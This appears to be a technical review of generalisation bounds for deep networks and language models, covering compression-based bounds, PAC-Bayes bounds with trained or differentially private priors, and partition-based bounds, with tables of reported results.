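$$\lceil d\,H(p)\rceil+2+L\left(16+\lceil\log_2 d\rceil\right)\text{ bits},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2p_k.$$

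For MNIST, Lotfi and colleagues used $d = 1{,}000$ and $L = 7$. If the seven values were equally common, the formula would give about 3,000 bits, in line with the 0.38 KB they report. Zhou and colleagues had compressed LeNet-5 to 6.23 KiB. The noise credit does not work with variable-length codes, so Lotfi and colleagues did not use it, and their bounds cover ordinary networks with fixed weights.

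The subspace accounts for most of the improvement. Replacing it with pruning, with everything else unchanged, raised the MNIST bound from 11.6% to 47.9%. On CIFAR-10, pruning could not compress the network below 57.8 KiB without losing accuracy, and the bound was 100%.

### How far above the network's own error?

The paper does not tabulate the test errors of the compressed networks, but one can estimate their training errors from the published sizes and bounds by solving the binary KL inverse for the training error. The test errors are probably not much higher, at least on the smaller datasets, because a few thousand numbers with seven possible values leave little room to memorise 50,000 images.

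| Dataset | Description | Training error, inferred | Bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 KiB | about 4% | 11.6% | 8 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.8 KiB | about 16% | 32.8% | 17 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KiB | about 32% | 58.2% | 26 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KiB | about 63% | 94.6% | 32 points |
| ImageNet | 46.3 KiB | about 73% | 93.5% | 20 points |

(The text of the paper gives 94.1% for ImageNet and the tables give 93.5%. The inferred training error is about the same either way.)

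If the test error is at least as high as the training error, the last column is an upper limit on the slack. These bounds are far from tight, except perhaps on MNIST. The compressed networks also make many more errors than ordinary ones. An 18-layer ResNet can get below 6% test error on CIFAR-10, while the compressed network misclassifies about a third of its own training images. Lotfi and colleagues chose the subspace dimension that gave the lowest bound, which meant accepting many training errors to get a shorter description.

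The trade-off is clearest on ImageNet. The network of Lotfi and colleagues takes only 0.3 bits per training image, close to the 30 KiB that Zhou and colleagues had hoped for, but its training accuracy is about 27% instead of 90%. The pruned MobileNet had a higher bound but a validation accuracy of 60%, so choosing between the two networks by their bounds would mean picking the much worse classifier.

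Replacing the random starting weights $\theta_0$ with pretrained ones tightens the bound considerably. When Lotfi and colleagues used the weights of a network trained on ImageNet, the bound fell from 58.2% to 35.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.6% to 81.3% on CIFAR-100. The prior is still valid because the earlier training did not use the CIFAR images, and the description now covers only the changes made afterwards. A prior trained on part of the same dataset lowers the bounds much further, to 1.4% on MNIST.

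Lotfi and colleagues found that wider networks did not give tighter bounds on CIFAR-10. The compression ratio improved as they widened the network, but the compressed size still grew slowly, and the lowest bound came from a network with slightly more weights than there were training images. In practice, larger networks usually generalise better, and Lotfi and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation of their method.

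### Language models and whole documents

Language models pose an extra problem, since the tokens in a text depend on one another. In a 2023 paper, Lotfi and colleagues treat each document as one example, whose loss is the average number of bits per token. Their bound multiplies the square-root penalty by the range of the smoothed loss, which is about 19 bits for GPT-2 if the smoothing weight is 0.1.

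The penalty is now so large that a model with 124 million weights needs a very short description. Lotfi and colleagues combined two restrictions and called the result SubLoRA. The first is LoRA, which limits the change in a weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices. A 768 by 768 matrix has about 590,000 entries, but the two thin matrices for a rank-4 change have only 6,144 in total. The second restriction generates the entries of the thin matrices from a random subspace, as in the image networks. LoRA is normally used to adapt a trained model, but they used it to train one from its random initialisation.

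| Compression of GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Bound, bits per token | Validation loss, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Uniform guessing | | 15.62 |

The slack is smallest for the random subspace, at 0.74 bits, although that model is the worst of the three. Some of the slack comes from how the training loss was measured, not from learning. To save time, Lotfi and colleagues measured the loss on 10,000 documents instead of millions, which cut the computation from three days on eight GPUs to 45 minutes on one. Allowing for this sampling adds about 0.2 bits at 95% confidence if the smoothing weight is 0.1.

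SubLoRA models with 354 to 849 million weights had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that larger models are more compressible. The differences are small, though, and when the bounds are on the rate of wrong next-token predictions, two of the four larger models had lower bounds than the smallest and two had higher ones.

They also applied SubLoRA to two yes-or-no classification tasks. The error bounds were 35.3% and 38.9% when training started from a pretrained GPT-2. When it started from random weights, they were 71.7% and 53.4%, both above the 50% error rate of random guessing.

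The SubLoRA model's ungrammatical text consists mostly of disconnected common words, so none of these bounds certifies a usable writer.

### Counting tokens instead of documents

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, made the sample larger instead of the model smaller. They bound

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\left[-\log_2p_h(X_i\mid x_{<i})\,\middle|\,x_{<i}\right],$$

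the average loss if we kept every context $x_{<i}$ in the training text and redrew only the token that follows it. For a fixed model, the difference between the expected loss on the next token and the actual loss has mean zero given everything that came before. A sequence with this property is called a martingale difference sequence, and Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's bound to such sequences. The formula keeps its shape, but $n$ is now the number of tokens.

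OpenWebText, the training corpus, has about 9 billion tokens, or roughly a thousand per document. If each of GPT-2's 124 million weights takes 2 bits and the loss has a range of 19 bits, the penalty is about 59 bits per token when documents are the examples and 1.9 bits when tokens are.

The new bound leaves much more room for complex models, so extreme compression no longer gives the tightest result. SubLoRA gave a bound of 10.49 bits per token, while Monarch matrices, which restrict the weights much less, gave 7.65. Quantising the published GPT-2 after ordinary training gave 7.61. Lotfi and colleagues then applied the bound to quantised versions of LLaMA 2, Meta's family of openly available models, using the 1.2-trillion-token Amber corpus.

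| Model, quantised after training | Weights | Bound, bits per token | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA 2, 2 bits per weight | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA 2, 2 bits per weight | 13 billion | 4.52 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA 2, 2 bits per weight | 70 billion | 6.14 | 14.97 |

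These models write usable text. A sample from the quantised GPT-2 small reads like a news report on a medical study and is grammatical throughout, though it lists Alzheimer's disease twice in one list of illnesses. People use the LLaMA models in practice.

Within each family, larger models have worse bounds because the penalty grows with the number of weights, even though the larger LLaMA models have lower training losses. At 2 bits per weight and with a range of 18 bits, the penalty is about 1.1 bits per token for 7 billion weights and 3.6 for 70 billion. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 2 raises the bound for the largest model from 6.14 to 7.33.

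The bound for the quantised GPT-2 small is also quite loose, at about 3 bits above the uncompressed model's validation loss of 4.35 bits.

Lotfi and colleagues also compared GPT-2 with Markov chains by computing the same kind of bound for both. A Markov chain predicts the next token from counts of how often each token followed the last few tokens.

| Previous tokens visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
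|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain, bound in bits per token | 11.3 | 10.5 | 15.3 | 22.4 | |
| Quantised GPT-2, bound in bits per token | 13.9 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 |

The bounds for Markov chains get worse beyond one token of context because the tables of counts become too long. GPT-2's bound of 7.6 is well below the best Markov chain bound, so it establishes that the model uses more than token frequencies and adjacent pairs. SubLoRA's document-level bound of 12.12 bits is above the bound of 11.3 for a table of token frequencies, so it doesn't establish that the model beats even that table.

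The main weakness of the token-level bound is that it doesn't cover new prompts from users. Lotfi and colleagues reply that most contexts allow many different continuations, so a model can't do well on redrawn tokens by remembering the original ones. They also estimated the bounded quantity for four sizes of GPT-2, using LLaMA 2 to redraw the tokens, and found correlations of 98% and 99% with accuracy and perplexity on other tasks. But almost any two measures of quality would correlate highly across four models from one family that improve steadily with size.

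Antibody design is a better fit because biologists there start from known sequences and ask which changes to make. For a model with 94 million weights trained on antibody sequences, the bound was 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

### A penalty that depends on the variance

Azuma's inequality uses only the range of the loss, although the loss on most tokens varies much less than its range allows. Finzi and colleagues derived an inequality that takes the observed variation into account. For a model with $N$ weights, quantised to $b$ bits each and trained on $D$ tokens, the gap between the bound and the original model's training loss is

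$$\mathcal C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}+\sqrt{2\mathcal C}+(\hat R_q-\hat R_h),\qquad \mathcal C\approx\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln2,$$

in nats per token. Here $V$ is the vocabulary size, $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies around the model's own expectation, $\sqrt{2\mathcal C}$ is the cost of smoothing, and the last term is the increase in training loss from quantisation. The largest term is now proportional to $\mathcal C$ instead of its square root, which helps when $\mathcal C$ is small.

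The Chinchilla scaling rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation is to use about 20 training tokens per weight. At that ratio and 3 bits per weight, $\mathcal C$ is about 0.1, and the four terms are roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, or 1.8 in total. The square-root penalty would be about 3 nats under the same conditions.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of language models that are publicly available along with their training data and intermediate versions. They quantised the models to 4 bits per weight with a standard method, but left out the largest, with 12 billion weights, because quantising it failed. Like the quantised LLaMA models, the Pythia models were trained in the ordinary way, without the restrictions that ruined the text generated by SubLoRA models.

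The bound improved as the models grew, with both the variation $\Sigma$ and the loss from quantisation falling. The improvement in the gap is limited, however, because the ratio $N/D$ stays fixed under Chinchilla scaling. At 4 bits per weight, the terms $\mathcal C\ln V$ and $\sqrt{2\mathcal C}$ therefore add up to about 2 nats for a model of any size.

To get a complexity that shrinks, Finzi and colleagues estimated how much information the model had learned instead of counting its weights. Their estimate uses a hypothetical sender and receiver who start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the training text one token at a time, encoding each with the current model, and both then train on that token. At the end the receiver has the text and the trained model, and the total message length is the sum of the losses during training. Subtracting the length of the same text encoded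 with the finished model leaves an estimate of the information in the model alone.

For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of $N$, so the information per training token falls with scale. But the estimate was larger than the plain count of quantised bits for every model Finzi and colleagues tested, and they expect it to become smaller only at 20 to 30 billion weights. They also acknowledge that it is not a proven upper limit, because the finished model might not be the shortest way to encode the text. The bounds computed from it are therefore projections and are not guaranteed to hold.

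### Shorter descriptions in 2026

*Requential Coding* (2026) uses a new compression method, based on self-generated training data, in the bound of Finzi and colleagues. Every complexity term in that bound shrinks as the compressed description gets shorter, so better compression tightens the bound. On 2 billion tokens of OpenWebText, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Bounds based on ordinary quantisation got worse over the same range.

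With Chinchilla scaling, the certified gap was 0.26 nats for the model with 247 million weights, compared with 1.8 nats in the worked example above. The two figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different models, but the newer one removes the main objection to the Pythia result, which was that most of the gap did not shrink with scale.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends compression bounds to a later stage of training, in which a language model is trained on problems whose answers a program can check. The usual i.i.d. argument fails here because the model generates its own attempts, so the distribution of the training data shifts as the model changes. The description of the model must also be extremely short, so the paper uses TinyLoRA, a very small variant of LoRA.

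Another way to shorten the description is to count a model's internal features instead of the bits in its weights. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, the complexity term is the logarithm of the number of ways to choose $P$ active features from $m$, which is at most $P\ln(em/P)$. For 1,000 features out of 16,000, this is about 3,800 nats, or less than 1 kB. Further terms cover the error from restricting the model to those features.

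This count leaves out the weights and the list of possible features, so the union bound holds only if neither depends on the examples used to compute the bound. In that case, a held-out bound on the same examples would cover the full model directly, with no complexity term.

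## What does a bound show when its prior was trained on part of the data?

A PAC-Bayes prior must be independent of the examples used to compute the bound, but it may depend on any other examples. Researchers can therefore split the training set, train a prior on one part, and compute the bound on the rest. On ten-class MNIST, this lowered the bound for one convolutional architecture from 21.7% to about 1.5%. Researchers disagree about how much of that improvement is due to PAC-Bayes.

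### How the split works

Suppose $n_0$ of the $n$ training examples (the prior set) go into training a prior $P_0$, and the other $m=n-n_0$ (the bound set) go into the bound. Once the prior set is fixed, $P_0$ is an ordinary fixed prior as far as the bound set is concerned, so the theorem applies to the bound set without any change to its proof. In the notation used so far, the version in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) is

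$$R(Q)\le\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\left(\hat R_2(Q),\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{m}\right),$$

where $\hat R_2(Q)$ is the average error on the bound set. The posterior $Q$ may depend on all $n$ examples, because the theorem covers every posterior. If it does, $\hat R_2(Q)$ is a training error, and the KL term is the price of having trained on the bound set.

Splitting the data divides the complexity term by fewer examples, so it tightens the bound only if the KL divergence falls by a larger factor than the sample size does. The table below shows the effect for 60,000 examples, 95% confidence and a 2% error on the bound set. The KL divergences are invented but realistic.

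| Prior set | Bound set | KL divergence (nats) | Complexity per example | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 6,000 | 0.100 | 15.1% |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 6,000 | 0.200 | 24.1% |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 100 | 0.0036 | 3.4% |
| 57,000 | 3,000 | 10 | 0.0059 | 3.9% |

The second row shows how much a split loosens the bound when it doesn't improve the prior. The prior in the last row is better than the one in the third, but too few examples remain for the bound.

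### From support vector machines to neural networks

Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2006), in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds*, split the data this way for support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. Their bound was tighter than the original PAC-Bayes bound. They also used it to choose the machines' settings, which gave accuracy that compared well with cross-validation and took much less computation.

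Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues (2012), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors*, added an "expectation prior" that needs no separate data, and two learning algorithms that push the classifier towards the prior during training.

One might think that splitting is only a makeshift for people who don't know the data distribution. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, proved otherwise for the linear PAC-Bayes bound,

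$$R(Q)\le\frac{\hat R(Q)}{\beta}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2\beta(1-\beta)n},\qquad 0<\beta<1.$$

If all the data enter this bound, the prior that minimises its expected value is the average posterior, taken over all the samples that might have arisen. Computing this "oracle" prior would require knowing the distribution. Yet even the oracle prior can lose to a prior that also uses part of the actual sample. With $\beta=1/2$, using a prior set gives a bound at least as good on average exactly when

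$$\frac{I}{n}-\frac{I_0}{m}\;\ge\;B+\ln\frac1\delta\left(\frac1m-\frac1n\right).$$

Here $I$ is the expected KL divergence from the oracle prior, and $I_0$ is the expected KL divergence from the best prior that may use the prior set. $B$ is the expected error on the bound set minus the expected error on the whole sample. This difference is zero if the split is random. The left side is the reduction in KL per example, and the last term is the penalty for having fewer examples.

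To demonstrate this, Dziugaite and colleagues adapted Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, whose weights accumulate noise from every training example. They gave the $t$-th of 100 examples a step size of $1/t$, so the early examples have the most influence. If no examples are set aside to train the prior, even the oracle prior gives an expected bound above 100%. With a prior that uses the first 24 examples, the expected bound is about 15%. So few examples are enough because the noise variance from each is proportional to $1/t^2$, which means the first 24 contribute about 98% of the total. A prior that includes this noise keeps the KL divergence small.

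For real networks, Dziugaite and colleagues could only approximate the best prior. They centred Gaussian posteriors on the weights found by SGD and obtained a bound of 11% on MNIST. Zhou and colleagues had earlier obtained 46% by compression, without using part of the data to train a prior. Lotfi and colleagues also credit Dziugaite and colleagues with bounds of 38% on Fashion-MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10.

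### Tighter risk certificates

The best-known results come from Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*. They trained an ordinary network on the prior set, using dropout (randomly switching off units) to limit overfitting, and centred a Gaussian prior on its weights. They started the posterior at this prior and trained it on all the examples by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound. They then computed the certificate from the bound set in the same way as Dziugaite and Roy in 2017, again at 96.5% confidence.

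They compared several training objectives. Let $L$ be the cross-entropy loss, clamped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $B=(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta))/(2n)$. Three of the objectives are

$$f_{\text{classic}}=L+\sqrt B,\qquad f_{\text{quad}}=\left(\sqrt{L+B}+\sqrt B\right)^2,\qquad f_{\lambda}=\frac{L}{1-\lambda/2}+\frac{2B}{\lambda(1-\lambda/2)}.$$

The classic objective is essentially the one Dziugaite and Roy used in 2017. The other two come from the inequality $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)\ge(p-q)^2/(2p)$ for $q<p$, which is tighter than the usual lower bound $2(p-q)^2$ when $p$ is below 1/4. For an accurate network with $L=0.01$ and $B=0.001$, the classic objective is 0.042 and the quadratic one is 0.019. A fourth objective, $f_{\text{bbb}}$, comes from earlier Bayesian work and is $L$ plus a tenth of $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)/n$.

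The table gives results for the objective with the lowest certificate in each setting, which was the quadratic objective on MNIST and the classic objective on CIFAR-10. The last column is the test error of the network at the centre of the prior.

| Dataset and network | Share of data in prior set | Bound | Test error | Test error of prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 fully connected layers | none | 31.55% | 9.21% | 87.92% |
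| MNIST, 3 fully connected layers | 50% | 2.79% | 2.02% | 2.02% |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | none | 21.65% | 5.13% | 94.78% |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 50% | 1.55% | 1.04% | 1.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, convolutional | 50% | 29.01% | 25.37% | 25.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, convolutional | 50% | 19.54% | 16.86% | 16.88% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, convolutional | 70% | 16.67% | 14.75% | 14.90% |

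Lotfi and colleagues summarise the work of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues as lowering the bound from 21.7% to 1.5% on MNIST and from 90.0% to 16.7% on CIFAR-10. Three of these figures match the original paper up to rounding, but the 90.0% does not appear there, because Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues ran no CIFAR-10 experiment without training the prior on part of the data. Lotfi and colleagues computed that value themselves by running the method with a data-independent prior, according to a note to another of their tables, which lists it as 89.9%.

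On MNIST, training the prior on part of the data produced a better network as well as a tighter bound. With a random prior, the convolutional network had to stay near its initial weights to keep the KL divergence down to about 6,200 nats, and its test error was 5.13%. With a trained prior, the divergence was below ten nats and the test error was about 1%.

The last digits of the certificates may not be reliable. Recomputing them from the printed error rates and KL divergences gives about 1.6% instead of 1.55% for MNIST, with 30,000 examples, and about 17.0% instead of 16.67% for CIFAR-10, with 15,000. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also used the certificates to choose the training settings, and argue that the union-bound correction for this is negligible. For 1,000 combinations of settings, the correction would add about 0.1 percentage points on MNIST and 0.4 on CIFAR-10.

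Choosing settings that give low certificates seems to work. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of the MNIST training data, lower certificates were associated with lower test errors, most clearly for the stochastic networks that the certificates cover.

### The prior-only comparison

Lotfi and colleagues also combined trained priors with their compression method. They trained a network normally on the prior set, used its weights as the starting point, and encoded only the later changes.

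| Dataset | Share of data in prior set | Bound with trained prior | Bound without |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50% | 1.4% | 11.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80% | 10.1% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 16.6% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 44.4% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 50% | 40.9% | 93.5% |

These are large improvements, but Lotfi and colleagues argue against reading much into them. In every row, the best bound came from a subspace of dimension zero, which means that nothing changed after the prior was ready. The certified network is simply the one trained on the prior set, and the bound set only measures its error. The sole remaining complexity cost is for having searched over the subspace dimension, at most $\ln D$ nats for a network with $D$ weights. The PAC-Bayes bound then reduces to

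$$R(h_0)\le\hat R_2(h_0)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(Dm/\delta)+2}{2m-1}},$$

where $h_0$ is the network trained on the prior set. This is Hoeffding's held-out bound with a slightly larger penalty.

Their objection also applies to other researchers' bounds. A PAC-Bayes bound penalises only the change from prior to posterior. It doesn't count what was learned while training the prior, and it puts no limit on how complex the prior network is. Minimising the bound therefore favours learning during the prior's training. Lotfi and colleagues found that the KL divergence between posterior and prior shrank to zero or nearly zero, particularly when the prior was trained on a large set.

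They propose a simple baseline, which applies Hoeffding's bound to the prior network's errors on the remaining data, without training the network further. On CIFAR-10, this was competitive with published PAC-Bayes bounds that used trained priors, and sometimes better. They argue that if a PAC-Bayes bound can't clearly beat this baseline, it doesn't explain why the network generalises, because it shows only that the prior already had a low validation error.

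The results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues support this. If their prior networks had the same error rates on the bound set as the finished stochastic networks, 1.27% on MNIST and 15.48% on CIFAR-10, the binary KL inverse with no KL term and the same confidence would give held-out bounds of about 1.4% and 16.3%. Both are slightly lower than the published certificates.

Lotfi and colleagues add that a compressed network can serve as a code for the training labels, as it did for CIFAR-10, but a bound with a trained prior provides no such code. The receiver would first need the prior network, whose length the bound does not count. They accept that their own transfer-learning bounds have a similar limitation, since those bounds cover the fine-tuning but not the earlier training on ImageNet.

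### What can be said in reply?

The bounds are still valid. The objection is about whether they explain generalisation, so someone who only wants a guaranteed error rate can ignore it, though that person could also use the held-out bound.

A more substantial reply is that the split wastes no data. Dziugaite and colleagues and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues both stress that their algorithms train on all $n$ examples, whereas a held-out bound requires excluding the bound set from training. This is an advantage if the posterior learns something from the bound set. The nine-layer CIFAR-10 network, with half the data in the prior set, gives an idea of how much the posterior learned and the trade-off involved. The prior's test error was 25.2%.

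| Objective for training the posterior | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| $f_{\text{classic}}$ | 25.4% | 29.0% |
| $f_{\text{quad}}$ | 24.5% | 30.3% |
| $f_{\lambda}$ | 23.1% | 37.3% |
| $f_{\text{bbb}}$ | 22.0% | 86.3% |

The more the posterior improved on the prior, the looser its bound became. The method uses all the data, but the second half, 25,000 images, added almost nothing to accuracy in the runs with the tightest bounds, and nothing in the run with the tightest bound of all. An ordinary network of the same design, trained on 95% of the data, had a test error of 19.5%.

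Dziugaite and colleagues have a better answer to the objection that bounds with trained priors are only held-out bounds in another form. Their MNIST posteriors are centred on the weights that SGD found using the whole training set, so the optimiser cannot shrink the KL divergence by keeping the posterior's centre at the prior's. A small divergence then means that the final weights are largely predictable from the part of the data used to train the prior. This is a form of stability in SGD that a validation error does not measure. It does not explain why the network trained on that part of the data generalised.

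### Private priors trained on all the data

One way to meet the objection is to train the prior on the same examples that enter the bound, then enlarge the bound to account for the dependence. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, do this by choosing the prior with a differentially private algorithm. A randomised algorithm is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if replacing any one example changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the prior can reflect the data distribution but hardly depends on any individual example.

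If $P_S$ is the private prior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\right)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_S)+\ln(4\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof compares the actual pair of sample and prior with an imaginary pair in which the prior came from a different, independent sample. Privacy guarantees that any event has probability for the actual pair of at most $e^k$ times its probability for the imaginary pair, plus a small $\beta$, where $k$ is called the approximate max-information. By the usual PAC-Bayes theorem, the bound fails for the imaginary pair with probability at most $\delta'$, for any chosen $\delta'$, so it fails for the actual pair with probability at most $e^k\delta'+\beta$. Setting $\beta=\delta/2$ and $\delta'=e^{-k}\delta/2$ makes this total $\delta$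 and adds $k$ nats to the complexity. The two terms with $\varepsilon$ are the resulting limit on $k/n$.

The privacy has to be strict for the bound to be tight. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon=1$ adds about 0.51 to the complexity per example, so even a posterior with no training errors and no KL divergence would have an error bound of about 40%. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the added complexity is about 0.006. *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017) makes $\varepsilon$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so the added complexity shrinks as fast as the KL term.

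Few practical training methods are private in this sense. Drawing the weights at random with probability proportional to $e^{-\tau L}$, where $L$ is the training loss, is private if $\tau$ is small, but exact draws are infeasible for a neural network. Dziugaite and Roy approximated them with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is SGD with added noise. They proved that a prior mean close enough to a private one is sufficient, but nobody could guarantee that a finite run gets that close, so their reported bounds assume that the run converged closely enough.

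With the private prior used in the 2018 method, networks with lower test error had much looser bounds. According to Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the method gave MNIST bounds of 21%, 35% and 65% for networks with test errors of 12%, 7% and 6%. For the first and last of these networks, an older bound by Lever and colleagues, which uses a prior based on the true distribution, gave 26% and 100%. With the same architecture, splitting the data gave a bound of 2.8% and a test error of 2.0%.

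In *From Privacy to Generalization*, Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026) removed the convergence assumption. They train the prior with DP-SGD, a standard private training method that limits the length of each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to every update. DP-SGD satisfies only weaker definitions of privacy than the 2018 theorem requires, so they derived explicit limits on its max-information $\kappa$. The complexity per example becomes $(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_S)+\kappa+\ln(4\sqrt n/\delta))/n$. They also cut the main penalty under the 2018 theorem's stricter definition from $\varepsilon^2/2$ to $\varepsilon^2/8$.

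On MNIST, they used a fully connected network with 1.2 million weights.

| Prior | Training error | Complexity per example | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the data | 10.4% | 0.136 | 32.5% |
| DP-SGD, batches that do not overlap | 16.3% | 0.034 | 27.3% |
| DP-SGD, random batches, several passes | 14.4% | 0.025 | 23.3% |

In the last row, $\kappa$ is 1,224 nats, which accounts for 0.020 of the 0.025 complexity. Most of the complexity therefore comes from training the prior, a term that would be absent if the data had been split. The posterior also contributes, since the bound for the private network alone was 24.8%, or 33.7% when the batches did not overlap.

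DP-SGD priors had a clearer advantage over data-independent priors for larger networks. On CIFAR-10, for networks with 5.9 million and 13.2 million weights, data-independent priors gave vacuous bounds, while DP-SGD priors gave error bounds of 78.2% and 75.7%, below the 90% error of random guessing. Lampert and colleagues believe these are the first non-vacuous bounds for networks of this size that use neither compression nor a data split and cover a training algorithm that people use in practice.

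However, the noise increases training error, and the larger CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 65% of its own training images. The compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues without trained priors also include a penalty for everything learned from the sample, and they are considerably lower on both datasets. At a fixed noise level, the limits on $\kappa$ grow in proportion to the sample size, so a larger sample lowers the penalty per example only if the experimenter also adds more noise. A network trained on more data may be able to tolerate this.

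## Can an ordinary trained network be certified without changing it?

Most informative bounds so far apply to networks that were altered to obtain the bound, by compressing the weights or adding noise to them, and these changes reduce accuracy. Someone who uses the ordinary network wants a bound that applies to its unaltered weights.

The held-out bound can certify an ordinary trained network without changing it, but it requires labelled examples that stay out of training. Certifying a network trained on all the available labelled data is harder. The random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues rules out informative bounds that use only the architecture, the sample size and the training error.

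### A bound from a partition of the inputs

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, divide the input space into $K$ cells and count the training examples $n_i$ that fall into each. For the 0–1 loss, their computable bound, stated to hold with probability at least $1-\gamma^{-\alpha}-\delta$, is

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\hat u\,\alpha\ln\gamma}+\frac{(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\ln(4K/\delta)}}{n}\sum_{i}\sqrt{n_i}+\frac{4|T|\ln(4K/\delta)}{n},$$

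$$\hat u=\gamma^2\left(\frac12\sum_i s_i^2+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}}\right)+\frac{\gamma}{2n}.$$

Here $s_i=n_i/n$ is the share of the training examples in cell $i$, $|T|$ is the number of cells that contain at least one training example, and $\gamma\ge1$ and $\alpha$ are constants fixed in advance. The proof splits the generalisation gap into two parts. The first comes from the difference between each cell's share of the sample and its true probability, and the second from the difference between the training error and the expected error within each cell. Using more cells reduces the sum of squares in $\hat u$ but increases the last two terms of the bound.

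Than and Phan applied the bound to 30 image classifiers from the PyTorch library, the largest with 645 million weights. They computed it on all 1,281,167 ImageNet training images, with 200 cells and 95% confidence. The table shows four of the networks, each with cells formed in two ways: around random points in pixel space and around the centres of clusters of validation images.

| Network | Training error | Test error | Bound, random cells | Bound, clustered cells |
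|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 19.2% | 28.4% | 55.9% | 45.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.1% | 23.9% | 49.8% | 39.6% |
| ConvNeXt Large | 3.8% | 15.6% | 40.5% | 30.3% |
| Vision transformer L/16 | 3.5% | 20.3% | 40.1% | 30.0% |

These figures are far below the 99.9% error of random guessing. But each bound is the training error plus a constant (36.7 points for random cells and 26.5 for clustered cells), so the network affects the bound only through its training error. (Nine other rows of the published table depart from this pattern for clustered cells, apparently because the entries are in the wrong order.) The vision transformer has the lowest bound of the four because it has the lowest training error, although ConvNeXt makes fewer test errors. Than and Phan report a correlation of 0.79 between the bound and the test error, the same as for the training error alone.

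They also have a more general bound that uses the network's error in each cell. One component of this bound has a correlation of 0.99 with test error across six networks, but that is unsurprising because they measured the error in each cell on the validation images, which makes the component a weighted sum of validation errors. When they computed the bound's whole penalty from training images instead, its correlation with test error was again only 0.79.

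### Why did another group get 87% and 91%?

Bazinet and colleagues used the partition-based bound as a baseline and obtained error bounds of 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 bound is slightly above the 90% error expected from random guessing, although the network's test error was 5.8%.

Sample size explains nearly all of the difference between the two accounts. After setting some images aside, Bazinet and colleagues had 43,200 training images for MNIST and 36,000 for CIFAR-10, about a thirtieth of ImageNet. They also used 99% confidence and corrected for trying 24 combinations of settings. Under those conditions, a perfectly even partition into 20 cells still gives a penalty of about 85 percentage points on MNIST and 89 on CIFAR-10. The four-point difference between their two bounds therefore reflects the number of images, not the difficulty of the task. Than and Phan's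 own bounds were also loose on a smaller dataset of about 80,000 news articles, at 78% to 81% for classifiers with test errors of 2% to 3%.

The penalty also shrinks slowly. If the number of cells grows with the square root of the sample size, the compromise Than and Phan recommend, the penalty falls like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

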